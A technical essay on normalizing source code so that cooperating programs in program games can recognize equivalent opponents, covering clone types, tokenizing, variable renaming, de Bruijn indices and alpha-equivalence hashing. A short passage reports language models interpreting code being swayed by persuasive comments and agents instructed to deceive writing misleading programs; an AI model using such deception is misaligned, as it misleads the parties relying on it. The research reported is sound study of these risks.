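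As with the 90% rule mentioned earlier, similarity above a threshold isn't transitive, so no normalizer can reproduce it. For the same reason, Bellon and colleagues scored the contest by pairs of clones instead of by groups. Consider three programs with ten lines each and a threshold of 80%:

- Program q is program p with lines 1 and 2 replaced, so p and q share eight lines, or 80%.
- Program r is program q with lines 3 and 4 replaced, so q and r also share 80%.
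- Programs p and r share only lines 5 to 10, or 60%.

The threshold accepts p with q and q with r, but not p with r. A normalizer cannot do the same, because if N(p) = N(q) and N(q) = N(r), then N(p) = N(r). It must either accept p with r or reject one of the pairs that pass the threshold. If it accepts every pair that passes, then replacing two more lines at a time produces, after five steps, a program that has no line in common with p but has the same normal form.

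Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Bellon and colleagues suggest the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. But if p is two edits from q and q is two edits from r, p and r can be four edits apart.

A program could do without normal forms and cooperate whenever its opponent's text is at least 80% similar to its own. Such a program would still be easy to exploit. An opponent can copy its text and insert one line:

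```python
def play(me, opp):
    return "D"
    ...
```

The new program always defects, because it returns before it reaches the comparison. If the original has five lines, the copy has six and shares five of them, which makes it 83% similar. The harmless type 3 variant that stores its comparison in `same` shares only four of its six lines, or 67%, so the threshold accepts the defector and rejects this variant.

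A higher threshold would exclude this defector, but a longer program could meet it and still defect. Inserting the same line into a 100-line cooperator gives a program that is 99% similar and always defects.

### The similarity bands

The line between type 3 and type 4 is hard to draw because two programs that compute the same function may share any amount of text. Roy and Cordy's 2018 paper describes how BigCloneBench, a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java methods, handles this by dividing types 3 and 4 into four bands by similarity.

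According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the procedure first removes comments and gives the code a standard layout. It then sets aside the type 1 and type 2 pairs. For each remaining pair of methods, it calculates the proportion of each method's lines or tokens (words and symbols) that also appears in the other, and takes the smaller of the two. The table applies the line-based version to variants of the cooperator.

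| Band | Similarity | Example | Behaves like the cooperator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strongly type 3 | 90% to under 100% | `return "D"` inserted into a ten-line cooperator (91%) | No |
| Strongly type 3 | 70% to under 90% | `return "D"` inserted into the five-line cooperator (83%) | No |
| Moderately type 3 | 50% to under 70% | Comparison stored in `same` (67%) | Yes |
| Weakly type 3 or type 4 | Under 50% | The expression beginning `"DC"` (20%) | Yes |

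In these examples, the programs that defect are in the higher bands. The opposite can also happen, so a program's band is a poor guide to whether it is safe.

The boundaries have little support. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out that BigCloneBench's boundaries weren't based on earlier benchmarks or human judgments, or tested for their effect on the results. Researchers still use the bands, though not always the same ones. For example, *MAGNET* (2025), which presents a machine-learning clone detector, counts everything from 70% to under 100% similarity as strongly type 3.

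About 95% of the pairs in BigCloneBench are in the lowest band, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate from a sample of 406 of them that 93.9% are not functionally similar. This contradicts *MAGNET*, which also describes the benchmark as well suited to testing whether a tool can recognize code with the same meaning, because most of its pairs are in that band.

The errors come from how the collection was made. The judges looked at one method at a time and recorded whether it performed a certain task, such as copying a file, even if that was only a small part of what it did. A program then paired every method that performed the task with every other. One method counts as copying a file because it uploads one to a server. A shared task is therefore poor evidence that two methods with little text in common compute the same function.

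### Type 4 is closest to the real target

Roy and Cordy's survey defines type 4 clones as fragments that perform the same computation. This is the only one of the four definitions that refers to behavior. A rule that accepted exactly the programs that compute the same function would be both sound and complete, with two qualifications for program games.

The survey's definition also requires the fragments to have different syntax, which separates type 4 from the other types. Carter and colleagues' original definition did not require this, and a cooperator does not need it, because the renamed variant is just as safe to accept as the one beginning `"DC"`.

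The other qualification is that the match must be exact. Svajlenko and Roy's definition includes code with "the same or similar functionality", which is too loose for a cooperator. The program that always defects and the normalizing cooperator both defect against every program outside the cooperator's class, and they differ only against members of the class. A test against a million randomly chosen programs would probably miss this difference, but it would let the defector exploit a cooperator that accepted it as a match.

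Even published examples of type 4 clones aren't always equivalent. In their 2008 paper, Roy and Cordy rewrite the function that adds and multiplies numbers, replacing its `for` loop with a `while` loop that starts at 0 instead of 1. The first multiplication therefore makes the product 0, and it stays 0. Their 2007 survey compares a loop that calculates a factorial with a recursive version. For a negative number, the loop leaves the result at 1, while the recursive version keeps calling itself without reaching its stopping case. These differences hardly matter for illustrating a type of clone, but in a program game where failing to halt counts as defecting, the second could turn a cooperator into a defector.

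### The part of each type that preserves behavior

A normalizer can be limited to removing differences that never change a program's moves, whatever type they belong to, so it doesn't have to accept a whole type. Roy and Cordy's survey describes a taxonomy by Balazinska and colleagues that comes closer to this approach, with 18 categories based mainly on which elements of a method have changed. One category, "superficial changes", covers differences that don't change the method's meaning, such as new names for parameters and local variables. Changes to constants and to the functions that a method calls have their own categories.

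This separates the type 2 examples correctly. Renaming `me` and `opp` is superficial, while replacing `"C"` with `"D"` changes a constant and replacing N with `len` changes a called function. The taxonomy needs one adjustment for program games, because it also treats the method's own name as superficial. If the game calls a function named `play`, a program that renames it can't make a move.

Type 3 needs a similar division. In Roy and Cordy's 2008 examples, swapping the lines that set the initial sum and product does not affect the program's behavior, because neither line uses the other's result. Moving the call to `foo` above the multiplication does affect it, because `foo` then receives the product from before the multiplication. Both edits only change the order of two lines, so a normalizer has to check which statements depend on which.

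| Type | Differences that are safe to remove | Differences that N must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comments and whitespace that have no role in the grammar | Python's indentation, spaces inside strings |
| 2 | Consistent new names for parameters and local variables | Moves and other literals, names of outside functions, data types that affect results |
| 3 | Extra, missing or reordered statements that affect no result | Statements that can change the move, and the order of those that depend on each other |
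| 4 | Different syntax for exactly the same computation | Any difference in the move against even one opponent |

No algorithm can find all the safe differences of types 3 and 4, so a sound normalizer can remove only those covered by rules that its author knows are behavior-preserving.

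## Removing whitespace, comments and layout

The weakest normalizer worth building removes the differences between type 1 clones: whitespace, layout and comments. It works on tokens, the smallest meaningful units of a program, such as names, numbers, strings and operators. There are four steps:

1. Decode the file's bytes into characters.
2. Split the characters into tokens.
3. Drop comments and any whitespace that has no role in the grammar.
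4. Print the remaining tokens in a standard form.

Python's standard library includes a tokenizer, so steps 2 to 4 need little code:

```python
import io
import tokenize as tk

def N(text):
    result = []
    for tok in tk.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(text).readline):
        kind = tk.tok_name[tok.type]
        if kind in ("COMMENT", "NL"):
            continue
        if kind in ("NEWLINE", "INDENT", "DEDENT"):
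            result.append((kind, ""))
        else:
            result.append((kind, tok.string))
    return str(result)
```

`NL` marks a line break that has no syntactic meaning, such as a blank line, and `NEWLINE` marks one that ends a statement. `INDENT` and `DEDENT` mark where the indentation gets deeper or shallower. N records that the indentation changed, but not by how many spaces.

### Two layouts of the cooperator

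Suppose one author submits the five-line normalizing cooperator with the usual four-space indentation, and another submits this version:

```python
def play( me,opp ):

  # Cooperate with programs like this one
  if N(opp)==N(me):
    return "C"
  else:
    return "D"
```

The tokenizer produces three extra tokens for the second version, one for the comment and two for line breaks, and N drops all three. Both programs then have the same 37 tokens:

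```text
def play ( me , opp ) : NEWLINE
INDENT if N ( opp ) == N ( me ) : NEWLINE
INDENT return "C" NEWLINE
DEDENT else : NEWLINE
INDENT return "D" NEWLINE
DEDENT DEDENT END
```

Some harmless differences remain. `'C'` and `"C"` are the same string in Python but different tokens. Redundant parentheses add tokens, and writing `if N(opp) == N(me): return "C"` on one line removes a `NEWLINE` and an `INDENT`.

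A program can also compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the token lists. This saves space, but the hash function must withstand deliberate attacks. With the older function MD5, an author can construct a cooperator and a defector with the same hash, persuade others to adopt the cooperator, and then submit the defector. Comparing the token lists themselves avoids this.

### Why a text substitution is not enough

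It is tempting to skip the tokenizer and delete whitespace with a search-and-replace command. *Code2Doc* (2025), which describes a dataset of documented code, treats two functions as exact duplicates if their texts match after removing comments and collapsing whitespace. That is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, where a wrong match costs one training example. In a program game, it would let a defector exploit this cooperator:

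```python
def play(me, opp):
    if N(opp) != N(me):
        print("Different program")
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

If N replaces every run of whitespace with one space, an opponent can submit the same text with `return "D"` moved four spaces to the left, so that it always runs, and the normal form stays the same. Tokenizing the two programs distinguishes them because the `DEDENT` token comes before a different `return` in each.

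Deleting all whitespace can also join tokens. In C, `a + ++b` and `a++ + b` both become `a+++b`, but if `a` and `b` are both 1, the first expression equals 3 and the second equals 2.

Comments cause a similar problem. A simple rule for Python would delete everything from a `#` to the end of the line, but a `#` inside a string doesn't start a comment. The statements `return "#C"[1]` and `return "#D"[1]` return C and D, but the rule reduces both to `return "`. A normalizer therefore needs a tokenizer for the language to tell comments from strings.

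### When layout or comments change a move

Even a correct tokenizer can discard something that affects a program's behavior.

| Feature | How it can affect a move | Safe treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | `return play.__doc__` returns the function's documentation, which could be C or D | Keep docstrings |
| Line-number macro | In C, `__LINE__` becomes the current line number, so a blank line above it changes the value | Insert the number before removing lines |
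| Quoted expression | In Python, `f"{1+1=}"` gives `1+1=2`, but `f"{1 + 1=}"` gives `1 + 1=2`, which is longer | Keep the original spacing |
| Encoding declaration | A comment at the top of a Python file determines how Python decodes its bytes | Decode the file before removing comments |
| Access to its own text | A program can count the comments in its own file or measure the length of `me` | Forbid file access and pass normal forms as `me` |

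A docstring is a string at the start of a function that explains what the function does. It looks like a comment, but Python stores it and the program can read it. The N above keeps docstrings because the tokenizer classifies them as strings. However, N mishandles expressions inside f-strings. Since version 3.12, Python's tokenizer has split f-strings into separate tokens, so N loses the spaces inside those expressions.

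Most of these cases can't harm a cooperator that avoids the features involved. Every program in its class has the same tokens, so if the cooperator never uses `__doc__` or opens its own file, neither does any other member. But a referee that normalizes every submission still needs the safe treatments, because other authors may use these features.

Encoding declarations are more dangerous to remove because they can change which tokens the file contains. The two bytes that represent é in UTF-8, the most common encoding, represent two characters in the older Latin-1. In UTF-7, visible characters can represent a line break, so text inside a comment in UTF-8 can become a command on a new line.

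The normalizer must therefore use the interpreter's decoding rule instead of guessing the encoding. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of how confidently language models complete code, used a library to guess the encoding of each of its 2,254 source files. A wrong guess would hardly matter there, but an opponent in a program game could choose a file that the library was likely to misread.

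### When the normalizer and the interpreter disagree

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) describes an attack that makes source code look different to a human reader than to a compiler. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, so that a line can mix English with Hebrew or Arabic. These characters change the order in which text is displayed, but compilers generally ignore them. An attacker who places them in comments or strings can make the displayed code look like a different, valid program.

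Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages. In their Python example, a function appears to subtract money from a bank account and leave a balance of 50. The word `return` looks like part of the docstring but is a command, so the function stops before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100.

These examples deceive human readers. A tokenizer that reads the characters in their stored order, as the compiler does, isn't affected by how they look on a screen. A normalizer can still introduce a disagreement of its own if it cleans up the characters before splitting them into tokens:

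- **Invisible characters.** In many languages, a pair of symbols ends a comment. If an invisible character separates them, the compiler treats the lines that follow as part of the comment. A normalizer that deletes invisible characters first would end the comment there and treat the same lines as code.
- **Look-alike letters.** Boucher and Anderson defined two functions whose names differ only in whether the letter H is Latin or Cyrillic. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages. A normalizer that replaced look-alike letters would give a call to one function the same normal form as a call to the other.

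Treating equivalent programs as different is safer than the reverse. Boucher and Anderson found that C# treats a variable name as the same with or without an invisible text-direction character. A normalizer that distinguishes the two spellings misses some harmless matches but is still sound.

The most direct solution is to use the interpreter's own tokenizer, which isn't always the one in the standard library. Before version 3.12, for example, Python's `tokenize` module was a separate implementation. A referee can also avoid the problem by running the normal forms, because the interpreter then never receives the original characters.

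The rules of the game can also limit which characters a program may contain. Boucher and Anderson's simplest defense is to ban characters that change text direction from source code. Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* also recommends a less restrictive rule, which bans them only if their effect extends beyond the comment or string that contains them. A program game can be stricter than a general-purpose language because the cooperator needs only unaccented letters and ordinary punctuation. The referee could reject everything else with little loss.

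Normal forms can also help people inspect a program before using it. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) recommends reformatting source code before a review, because an attacker can disguise a command as a comment or indent it so far that some editors don't show it.

### Comments as messages

A comment doesn't affect how its own program runs, but other programs can read it. An author could use a comment to state which version of a normalizer the program uses. A defector can include the same comment, so it is only as reliable as the author who wrote it.

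If N is part of a program, it removes comments only from the texts that program compares, so other programs can still read the comments. If a referee passes on only normal forms, no program can read them. An author could instead put a message in an unused string, which this N would keep, but the extra tokens would prevent a match with any program that lacked the same message.

Comments matter more when a large language model interprets the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses such models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, so a persuasive comment could influence the result. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players write their strategies in prose for a language model to interpret. These strategies have no boundary between comments and code, so a tokenizer cannot safely remove anything.

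An experiment in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* suggests that models can understand code well without comments. The researchers gave language models 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then removed the comments and docstrings and replaced the class names with uninformative ones. The best model, o4-mini, was 87.6% accurate on the original code and 88.0% accurate on the altered code.

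The strategies came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to mislead anyone. In another experiment, the researchers told some agents to use deception where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Only these agents regularly wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Stripping comments would remove one way to do this, but misleading variable names would remain.

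### How many duplicates differ only in layout

The best evidence on how often files differ only in layout comes from *DéjàVu*, a 2017 study of 428 million files from about 4.5 million projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The study excludes forks, which are projects that GitHub records as copies of other projects. Máj, who wrote the study with Lopes and colleagues, reprints it in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023).

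The researchers calculated two hashes for each file. The file hash covers every byte, so one extra space changes it. The token hash covers a list of the words and numbers in the file and how often each one occurs. It ignores comments, whitespace, punctuation, operators and the order of the words.

| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct file hashes (millions) | Distinct token hashes (millions) | Reduction |
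|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 6.7% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 12.0% |
| Python | 31.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 5.9% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 13.0% |
| Total | 427.8 | 84.9 | 77.4 | 8.8% |

The token hash finds 7.4 million more duplicates than the file hash, which raises the share of duplicate files from 80.2% to 81.9%. (The study's abstract gives the 80.2% figure as 70%, which doesn't match the study's own counts.) Most duplicates are therefore exact copies, and ignoring layout adds few more.

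A sound layout normalizer would add even fewer, because the token hash also gives the same value to programs that behave differently. Changing `==` to `!=` in the cooperator doesn't change its token hash, and neither does swapping `"C"` and `"D"`. Either change produces a program that defects against the cooperator. The researchers considered reordered files unlikely to affect their results and found none in the pairs they sampled, but an opponent could write one on purpose.

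Token hashing also caused some errors. The simple tokenizer, used for several languages, sometimes mistook complex JavaScript regular expressions for comments. It also found so few tokens in binary files with Java file names that unrelated files were grouped together. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) applied a similar hash to Python functions and found matches between blocks that differed in their special characters, for example because one set a variable to an empty list. All blocks without tokens also had the same hash.

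Other matches were ones a layout normalizer should find. One Python file became ten times larger when someone replaced each tab with eight spaces, and some C and C++ files differed only by hundreds of kilobytes of comments.

Newer studies report different rates of copying but don't repeat the comparison between the two hashes. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* started with 430,359 files in 14 languages and kept 296,543 after removing exact copies, so 31% were duplicates, many of them empty files. In *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021), 86% of the files had no exact copy, while in *DéjàVu* 60% of the Java files were distinct.

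The 2021 study also compared individual methods, which are closer in size to a five-line cooperator than whole files are. It found that 97.7% of the pairs of identical methods came from files that differed elsewhere, so counts of duplicate files miss most of the copying of individual methods.

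## Renaming variables consistently

Two programs with identical layouts may still name their inputs differently, with `me` and `opp` in one and `mine` and `theirs` in the other. A normalizer can replace both pairs with the same standard names. Renaming is safe only for names the program itself introduces, and only if the normalizer keeps different variables distinct.

### Bound names, free names and capture

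A name's scope is the part of a program in which it has a particular meaning. In the normalizing cooperator, which tests `N(opp) == N(me)`, the scope of `me` and `opp` is the body of `play`. They are bound because they are parameters of `play`. `N`, which is built into the language, is free because `play` uses it without declaring it.

If a function assigns to a name anywhere in its body, Python normally treats that name as local throughout the function. Adding the line `N = 0` at the end of `play` would therefore make the comparison fail, even though the new line never runs. Instead of guessing which names are local, a normalizer can use the standard-library module `symtable`, which lists them for each function.

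Renaming can also go wrong by accident. This version of the exact-match test takes its two inputs one at a time:

```python
lambda me: lambda opp: opp == me
```

Renaming `opp` to `me` gives `lambda me: lambda me: me == me`. Both sides of the test now refer to the inner parameter, so the program compares its opponent's text with that same text and the test always passes. This mistake is called capture, because the inner parameter takes over a name that belonged to the outer one.

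Two programs are alpha-equivalent if renaming bound names, without capture, turns one into the other. Alpha-equivalent programs behave alike as long as they can't read their own variable names, so a normalizer is sound if it gives two programs the same normal form only when they are alpha-equivalent.

### Numbering names in order of first appearance

The simplest method replaces the first bound name in the program with `%1`, the next new one with `%2`, and so on. It can work on the list of tokens that the layout normalizer produces:

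```python
def rename(tokens, bound):
    number = {}
    result = []
    for kind, text in tokens:
        if kind == "NAME" and text in bound:
            number.setdefault(text, len(number) + 1)
            text = "%" + str(number[text])
        result.append((kind, text))
    return result
```

Here `bound` is the set of parameters and local variables. If a referee does the normalizing, players can submit the exact-match cooperator, and every choice of parameter names gives this form:

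```text
def play(%1, %2):
    if %2 == %1:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

Python doesn't allow a percent sign in a name, so new names that contain one can't capture a free name. A referee that runs the normal forms needs legal names, such as `v1` and `v2`, and must then check that the language has no built-in function called `v1`.

This short version identifies a variable by its spelling, which is not enough for longer programs. One author may use `x` for a local variable in each of two functions, while another uses `x` in one and `y` in the other. Numbering by spelling would give their programs different normal forms. Worse, if one function has a parameter named `len` and another calls Python's built-in `len`, `rename` would replace both. A full version uses the scope rules to number each variable separately.

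### Replacing names with distances

In *Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies*, N. G. de Bruijn (1972) removed bound names from the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made up of functions and function calls, in which the symbol λ introduces a parameter. Renaming took a lot of computer time and programming effort, both to avoid capture and to check whether two expressions differed only in their bound names. De Bruijn replaced each use of a bound name with the number of λs counted outward from that use, up to and including the one that introduces the name. These numbers are now called de Bruijn indices, and many later authors start them at 0 instead of 1.

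In `lambda me: lambda opp: opp == me`, the λ nearest to the comparison introduces `opp` and the next one out introduces `me`. Replacing each name with its λ's position in that count gives `λ λ %1 == %2`, where the percent sign distinguishes an index from an ordinary number.

The same variable can have different indices in different places. In `lambda me: lambda opp: (lambda x: x == me)(opp)`, `me` is used inside the additional function `lambda x`, so its index there is 3 rather than 2. For free names, de Bruijn keeps an ordered list and continues counting into it, as if extra λs outside the expression introduced them. In the paper's example, the free name w becomes 5 in one place and 3 in another. A program game doesn't need this list, since the language fixes the meaning of free names and the normalizer can leave them unchanged.

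The notation is hard for people to read, and de Bruijn recommended translating into it automatically and back afterward. The difficulty matters little if only a computer reads the normal forms.

Both methods keep `opp == me` and `opp == opp` apart, while replacing every bound name with one placeholder merges them:

| Test | One placeholder | First appearance | De Bruijn index |
|---|---|---|---|
| `opp == me` | `ID == ID` | `%2 == %1` | `%1 == %2` |
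| `opp == opp` | `ID == ID` | `%2 == %2` | `%1 == %1` |
| `me == opp` | `ID == ID` | `%1 == %2` | `%2 == %1` |

A program that tests `opp == opp` always cooperates. Merging it with the cooperator is unsound but doesn't cost the cooperator anything, because a program that always cooperates can't exploit anyone. A cooperator that stores its moves in variables is easier to exploit:

```python
def play(me, opp):
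    same = "C"
    other = "D"
    if N(opp) == N(me):
        return same
    else:
        return other
```

A defector can copy this text and change `return same` to `return other`. If N uses one placeholder for all bound names, the two texts have the same normal form, and the cooperator gets 0. If N numbers the names instead, the defector's copy has `return %4` where the original has `return %3`, so the forms differ. Swapping the two return statements also changes the form, because the literals stay fixed and the assignments tie each number to one literal.

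For whole programs, first-appearance numbering and De Bruijn indices treat the same texts as equivalent, so the choice between them doesn't affect which programs cooperate with each other. First-appearance numbering is easier in Python, where a program can assign to the same variable many times, so a De Bruijn index has no obvious assignment to count to. De Bruijn indices suit languages in which each name has exactly one binder.

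### Names that have to stay the same

| Name | Example | Why N must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry function | `play` | The game looks for a function with this name |
| Outside function | `len(opp)` | Another function would return something else |
| Field or method | `opp.startswith("def")` | `endswith` would test the other end of the text |
| Keyword argument | `sorted(texts, reverse=True)` | `reverse` is the name of a parameter inside `sorted` |

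Keyword arguments are easy to get wrong because the same word can have two roles in one call. In `sorted(texts, reverse=reverse)`, the word before the equals sign is a parameter of Python's function and must keep its name, while the one after it may be a local variable. The tokens are identical, so the normalizer has to use their positions to tell them apart.

The entry function's parameters can cause the same problem. If the game calls `play(me=text1, opp=text2)`, a program whose parameters are named `mine` and `theirs` stops with an error. Parameter names are therefore safe to change only if the game passes the two texts by position.

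A normalizer can rename a program's own helper functions and their parameters if it updates every call, because nothing outside the program refers to them. It could also rename fields that the program defines, but Python code can look up a field from a string, as in `getattr(record, "move")`, so it is safer to leave all field names alone.

### Programs that read their own variable names

Reflection is a program's ability to inspect its own code or variables while it runs. With reflection, even a consistent renaming can change a move:

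```python
def play(me, opp):
    if "opp" in locals():
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Python's `locals` function lists the current local variables by name. The program above cooperates, but if its second parameter is called `them` instead, it defects. Both versions have the same normal form, because N renames the parameter and leaves the quoted string unchanged. A less obvious case uses Python's f-strings:

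```python
def play(me, opp):
    C = 1
    return f"{C=}"[0]
```

The expression `f"{C=}"` produces the text `C=1`, and `[0]` selects its first character, so the program cooperates. Renaming the variable `C` to `D` makes it defect.

As with layout, these features can't harm a cooperator that avoids them, but a referee that renames variables may change how other authors' programs behave. The rules can ban reflection, or N can leave all names unchanged in any program that uses it. N also has to detect indirect lookups, such as `eval("opp")`, which finds a variable from a string.

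### Comparing large programs by hash

Converting two five-line programs and comparing the results takes negligible time. Hashing becomes useful when there are many programs. A tournament of 1,000 programs has 499,500 pairs, but the referee can normalize and hash each program once, then compare the short hashes.

Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers (2024), in *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence*, prove that two lambda terms without free variables are alpha-equivalent exactly when their de Bruijn forms are identical. For whole programs, an ordinary hash of the de Bruijn form is therefore enough.

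Parts of programs, such as the subroutines that Howard proposed comparing, are harder to compare because they may use variables from the code around them. Consider these two tests:

```python
lambda me: lambda opp: (lambda x: x == me)(opp)
lambda me: lambda opp: (lambda t: (lambda x: x == opp)(t))(opp)
```

The innermost function in both programs is `λ %1 == %3`. The index 3 refers to `me` in the upper program but to `opp` in the lower one, because the lower one has an extra function in between. The upper program therefore compares the two texts, while the lower one compares the opponent's text with itself. The reverse error also occurs when two copies of `lambda x: x == me` are at different depths, because their indices for `me` differ.

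Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence*, solve this for compilers, which look for repeated expressions so that they can compute each one only once. Their method first gives every bound variable in the program a distinct name, then works from the smallest expressions outward:

1. For each expression, it records the shape, with blanks in place of the free variables, and a map from each free variable to the positions where it occurs.
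2. At a function definition, it removes the parameter from the map and stores its positions in the shape, without its name.
3. At a function call, it combines the maps of the function and its argument by adding the entries of the smaller map to the larger one.

This record contains enough information to rebuild the expression, apart from the names of its bound variables. Two expressions that aren't alpha-equivalent can therefore get the same hash only through a collision.

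The last step keeps the method fast. Each time a piece of code is on the smaller side of a call, the whole call is at least twice as large as that side, so this can happen to the piece only about log₂ n times in a program of n nodes. Each change to a map takes up to log n steps, so the total time grows in proportion to n(log n)². The fastest correct method that Maziarz and colleagues knew of takes roughly quadratic time in the worst case, because it rehashes a function's whole body at each enclosing definition.

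They timed both methods on expressions from machine learning. On a 12,975-node expression from the language model BERT, the new method took 3.6 milliseconds and the older one took 820. On an 840-node expression, the new method took 0.14 milliseconds and the older one took 0.30.

Maziarz and colleagues also prove that with 128-bit hashes, the probability of any collision is below one in ten billion, even for a program with a billion nodes. The proof assumes a randomly chosen hash function, so a referee using this method should draw the random seed after the players have submitted their programs, when it is too late to search for a collision.

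Blaauwbroek and colleagues go further by taking into account the code that surrounds each expression. Their example contains the call `x t` four times, with two different variables named `x`:

```text
λt. (λx. x t (λy. x t)) (λz. λx. x t (λy. x t))
```

The earlier method first has to rename one of the variables, so it matches the calls in two pairs. The new method matches all four because the two functions that introduce `x` are themselves equivalent. The paper defines this equivalence in two ways. In the first, two expressions are equivalent if a program could compute them once and share the result, possibly through a chain of such steps. In the second, the program is a graph in which each variable points back to its binder, and two expressions are equivalent if the same paths lead from both. The paper proves that the definitions agree and gives a hashing algorithm that runs in time proportional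 to n log n.

In tests on artificial terms, the algorithm ran about as fast as the earlier method, and faster on long, unbalanced terms. Blaauwbroek and colleagues also applied it to more than 520,000 definitions, theorems and proofs from the proof assistant Coq. Storing each repeated expression once reduced the graph by 88%, from over 2 billion nodes to about 250 million. The algorithm doesn't cover functions that call each other in a cycle.

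This stricter treatment of context limits Howard's proposal. Two variables match only if the functions that introduce them match, so a subroutine that uses `me` from the main function can match another only if the two main functions match in full. The subroutine can be compared on its own only if it receives both texts as parameters.

### Unison, a language that identifies code by hash

Unison is a functional programming language that already stores code in this way. Unison's *The big idea* explains that the hash of a definition's syntax tree identifies it, while its name is a separate label. The function `increment n = n + 1`, for example, becomes roughly this before hashing:

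```text
#arg1 -> #a8s6df921a8 #arg1 1
```

`#arg1` is the numbered parameter, and `#a8s6df921a8` is the hash of the addition function. The Unison language reference specifies a 512-bit hash from the SHA3 family, which is designed to resist deliberate collisions.

Replacing free names with hashes is more thorough than keeping their spelling. If a player replaces N with `len`, the program's hash changes because the two functions have different hashes. If two players write the same helper function under different names, the hashes still match. In an example from Unison's *Functions*, a programmer adds a function called `doReMi`, and the system reports that it is also named `abc`. The name of the entry function doesn't affect the hash either, so a player in a Unison program game could submit a hash instead of a function called `play`.

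Hashing doesn't make the comparison more tolerant of other differences. If two authors write the body of a helper function differently, every definition that depends on it gets a different hash. Unlike the configuration language Dhall, Unison doesn't evaluate code before hashing it.

A normalizer that removes too many names can make data types with different meanings identical. Unison identifies a *structural* type only by its structure. Unison's *Unique types* gives the example of one type for the four card suits and another for the four compass directions. Both consist of four values without further data, so Unison treats them as the same type and accepts a direction where a function takes a suit. In a program game, one player might declare the moves as `Cooperate | Defect` and another as `Defect | Cooperate`. If these types are structural, Unison identifies each move only by its position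 and treats one player's `Cooperate` as the other's `Defect`.

The `unique` keyword prevents this by including a generated identifier in the type's hash. Types are now unique by default, according to Unison's *User-defined data types*. But if two players each declare their own unique type, the types get different identifiers and the players' programs no longer match. The game should therefore supply one type for both players to use.

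Unison is in practical use. Its version 1.0 announcement reports more than 139,000 published definitions and states that the software coordinating Unison's cloud service is written entirely in the language. Version 1.1.0 followed in January 2026 (Mark, 2026, *Unison 1.1.0 is here*). The approach has also spread to an existing language, TypeScript. *Introducing tcm* (Lisowski, 2026) presents a tool that stores ordinary TypeScript code by hash, and credits Unison for most of the model. tcm's *Code, not files* specifies that formatting and local names don't affect the hash.

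### Differences that renaming leaves in place

Renaming leaves the structure of a program unchanged, so several harmless variants of the cooperator still have different normal forms.

Changing the order of parameters can change a program's normal form without changing its behavior. Suppose an author writes `def play(opp, me)` instead of `def play(me, opp)` and keeps the test `opp == me`. The game passes the program's own text first, so `opp` now holds that text and `me` holds the opponent's. The result is the same because equality is symmetric, but the test becomes `%1 == %2` instead of `%2 == %1`. Reversing the parameters of a helper function also changes the form, even if the author reverses the arguments in every call.

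Storing the result of the comparison in an extra temporary variable, `same`, adds the line `%3 = %2 == %1`, which renaming cannot remove, and changes the condition to `if %3`.

**Statement order.** One author computes `a = N(me)` before `b = N(opp)`, and another computes `b` first. Both then test `b == a`:

| `a` first | `b` first |
|---|---|
| `%3 = N(%1)` | `%3 = N(%2)` |
| `%4 = N(%2)` | `%4 = N(%1)` |
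| `if %4 == %3:` | `if %3 == %4:` |

Swapping two lines changed all three, because the numbers follow the order in which the names appear. A normalizer that also sorts statements should therefore number the variables after sorting. It can't sort by the original variable names, because the normal form must not depend on them. Unison faces a similar problem with definitions that refer to each other in a cycle. It hashes each definition without the references that form the cycle, sorts the definitions by these hashes, and then numbers them.

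Maziarz and colleagues use the term "graph equivalence" for a broader relation that ignores temporary variables and the order of independent definitions. They chose not to adopt this relation because in a compiler these details can reflect decisions about when to compute a value and how long to keep it in memory. In a program game, only the final moves affect the score, so a cooperator can safely ignore such decisions if the computations always halt and have no side effects.

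## Rewriting syntax trees to a standard shape

Renaming does not remove differences such as extra temporary variables, reversed branches and reordered statements. A normalizer can remove these by parsing the program into a syntax tree and applying rewrite rules, each of which replaces one pattern in the tree with another. Most useful rules preserve behavior only under certain conditions, and an opponent can exploit any condition that the normalizer fails to check.

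### What parsing removes

Python's standard library includes a parser, so a basic tree normalizer is very short:

```python
import ast

def N(text):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(text))
```

`ast.parse` builds the tree and `ast.dump` prints it without line numbers. The exact-match cooperator's tree looks roughly like this:

```text
FunctionDef play (me, opp)
    If
        test:   Compare
                    left:     Name opp
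                    operator: Eq
                    right:    Name me
        body:   Return "C"
        orelse: Return "D"
```

The tree omits comments, blank lines and redundant parentheses. It stores `'C'` and `"C"` as the same constant, and it doesn't record whether an `if` takes one line or two. Parsing therefore removes the harmless differences that remained in the token list.

Parentheses that change an expression's meaning also change the shape of its tree. The Python documentation's *ast* page contrasts `x < 4 < 3` with `(x < 4) < 3`. The first means `x < 4 and 4 < 3`, which is never true. The second compares the result of `x < 4`, which counts as 1 or 0, with 3, so it is always true when x is a number.

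Parsing also fixes two problems with f-strings. The token normalizer lost the spaces in `f"{1 + 1=}"`, but the parser keeps them by storing `1 + 1=` as a text constant. The tree for `f"{C=}"` also stores `C=` as text, which stays the same when N renames the variable.

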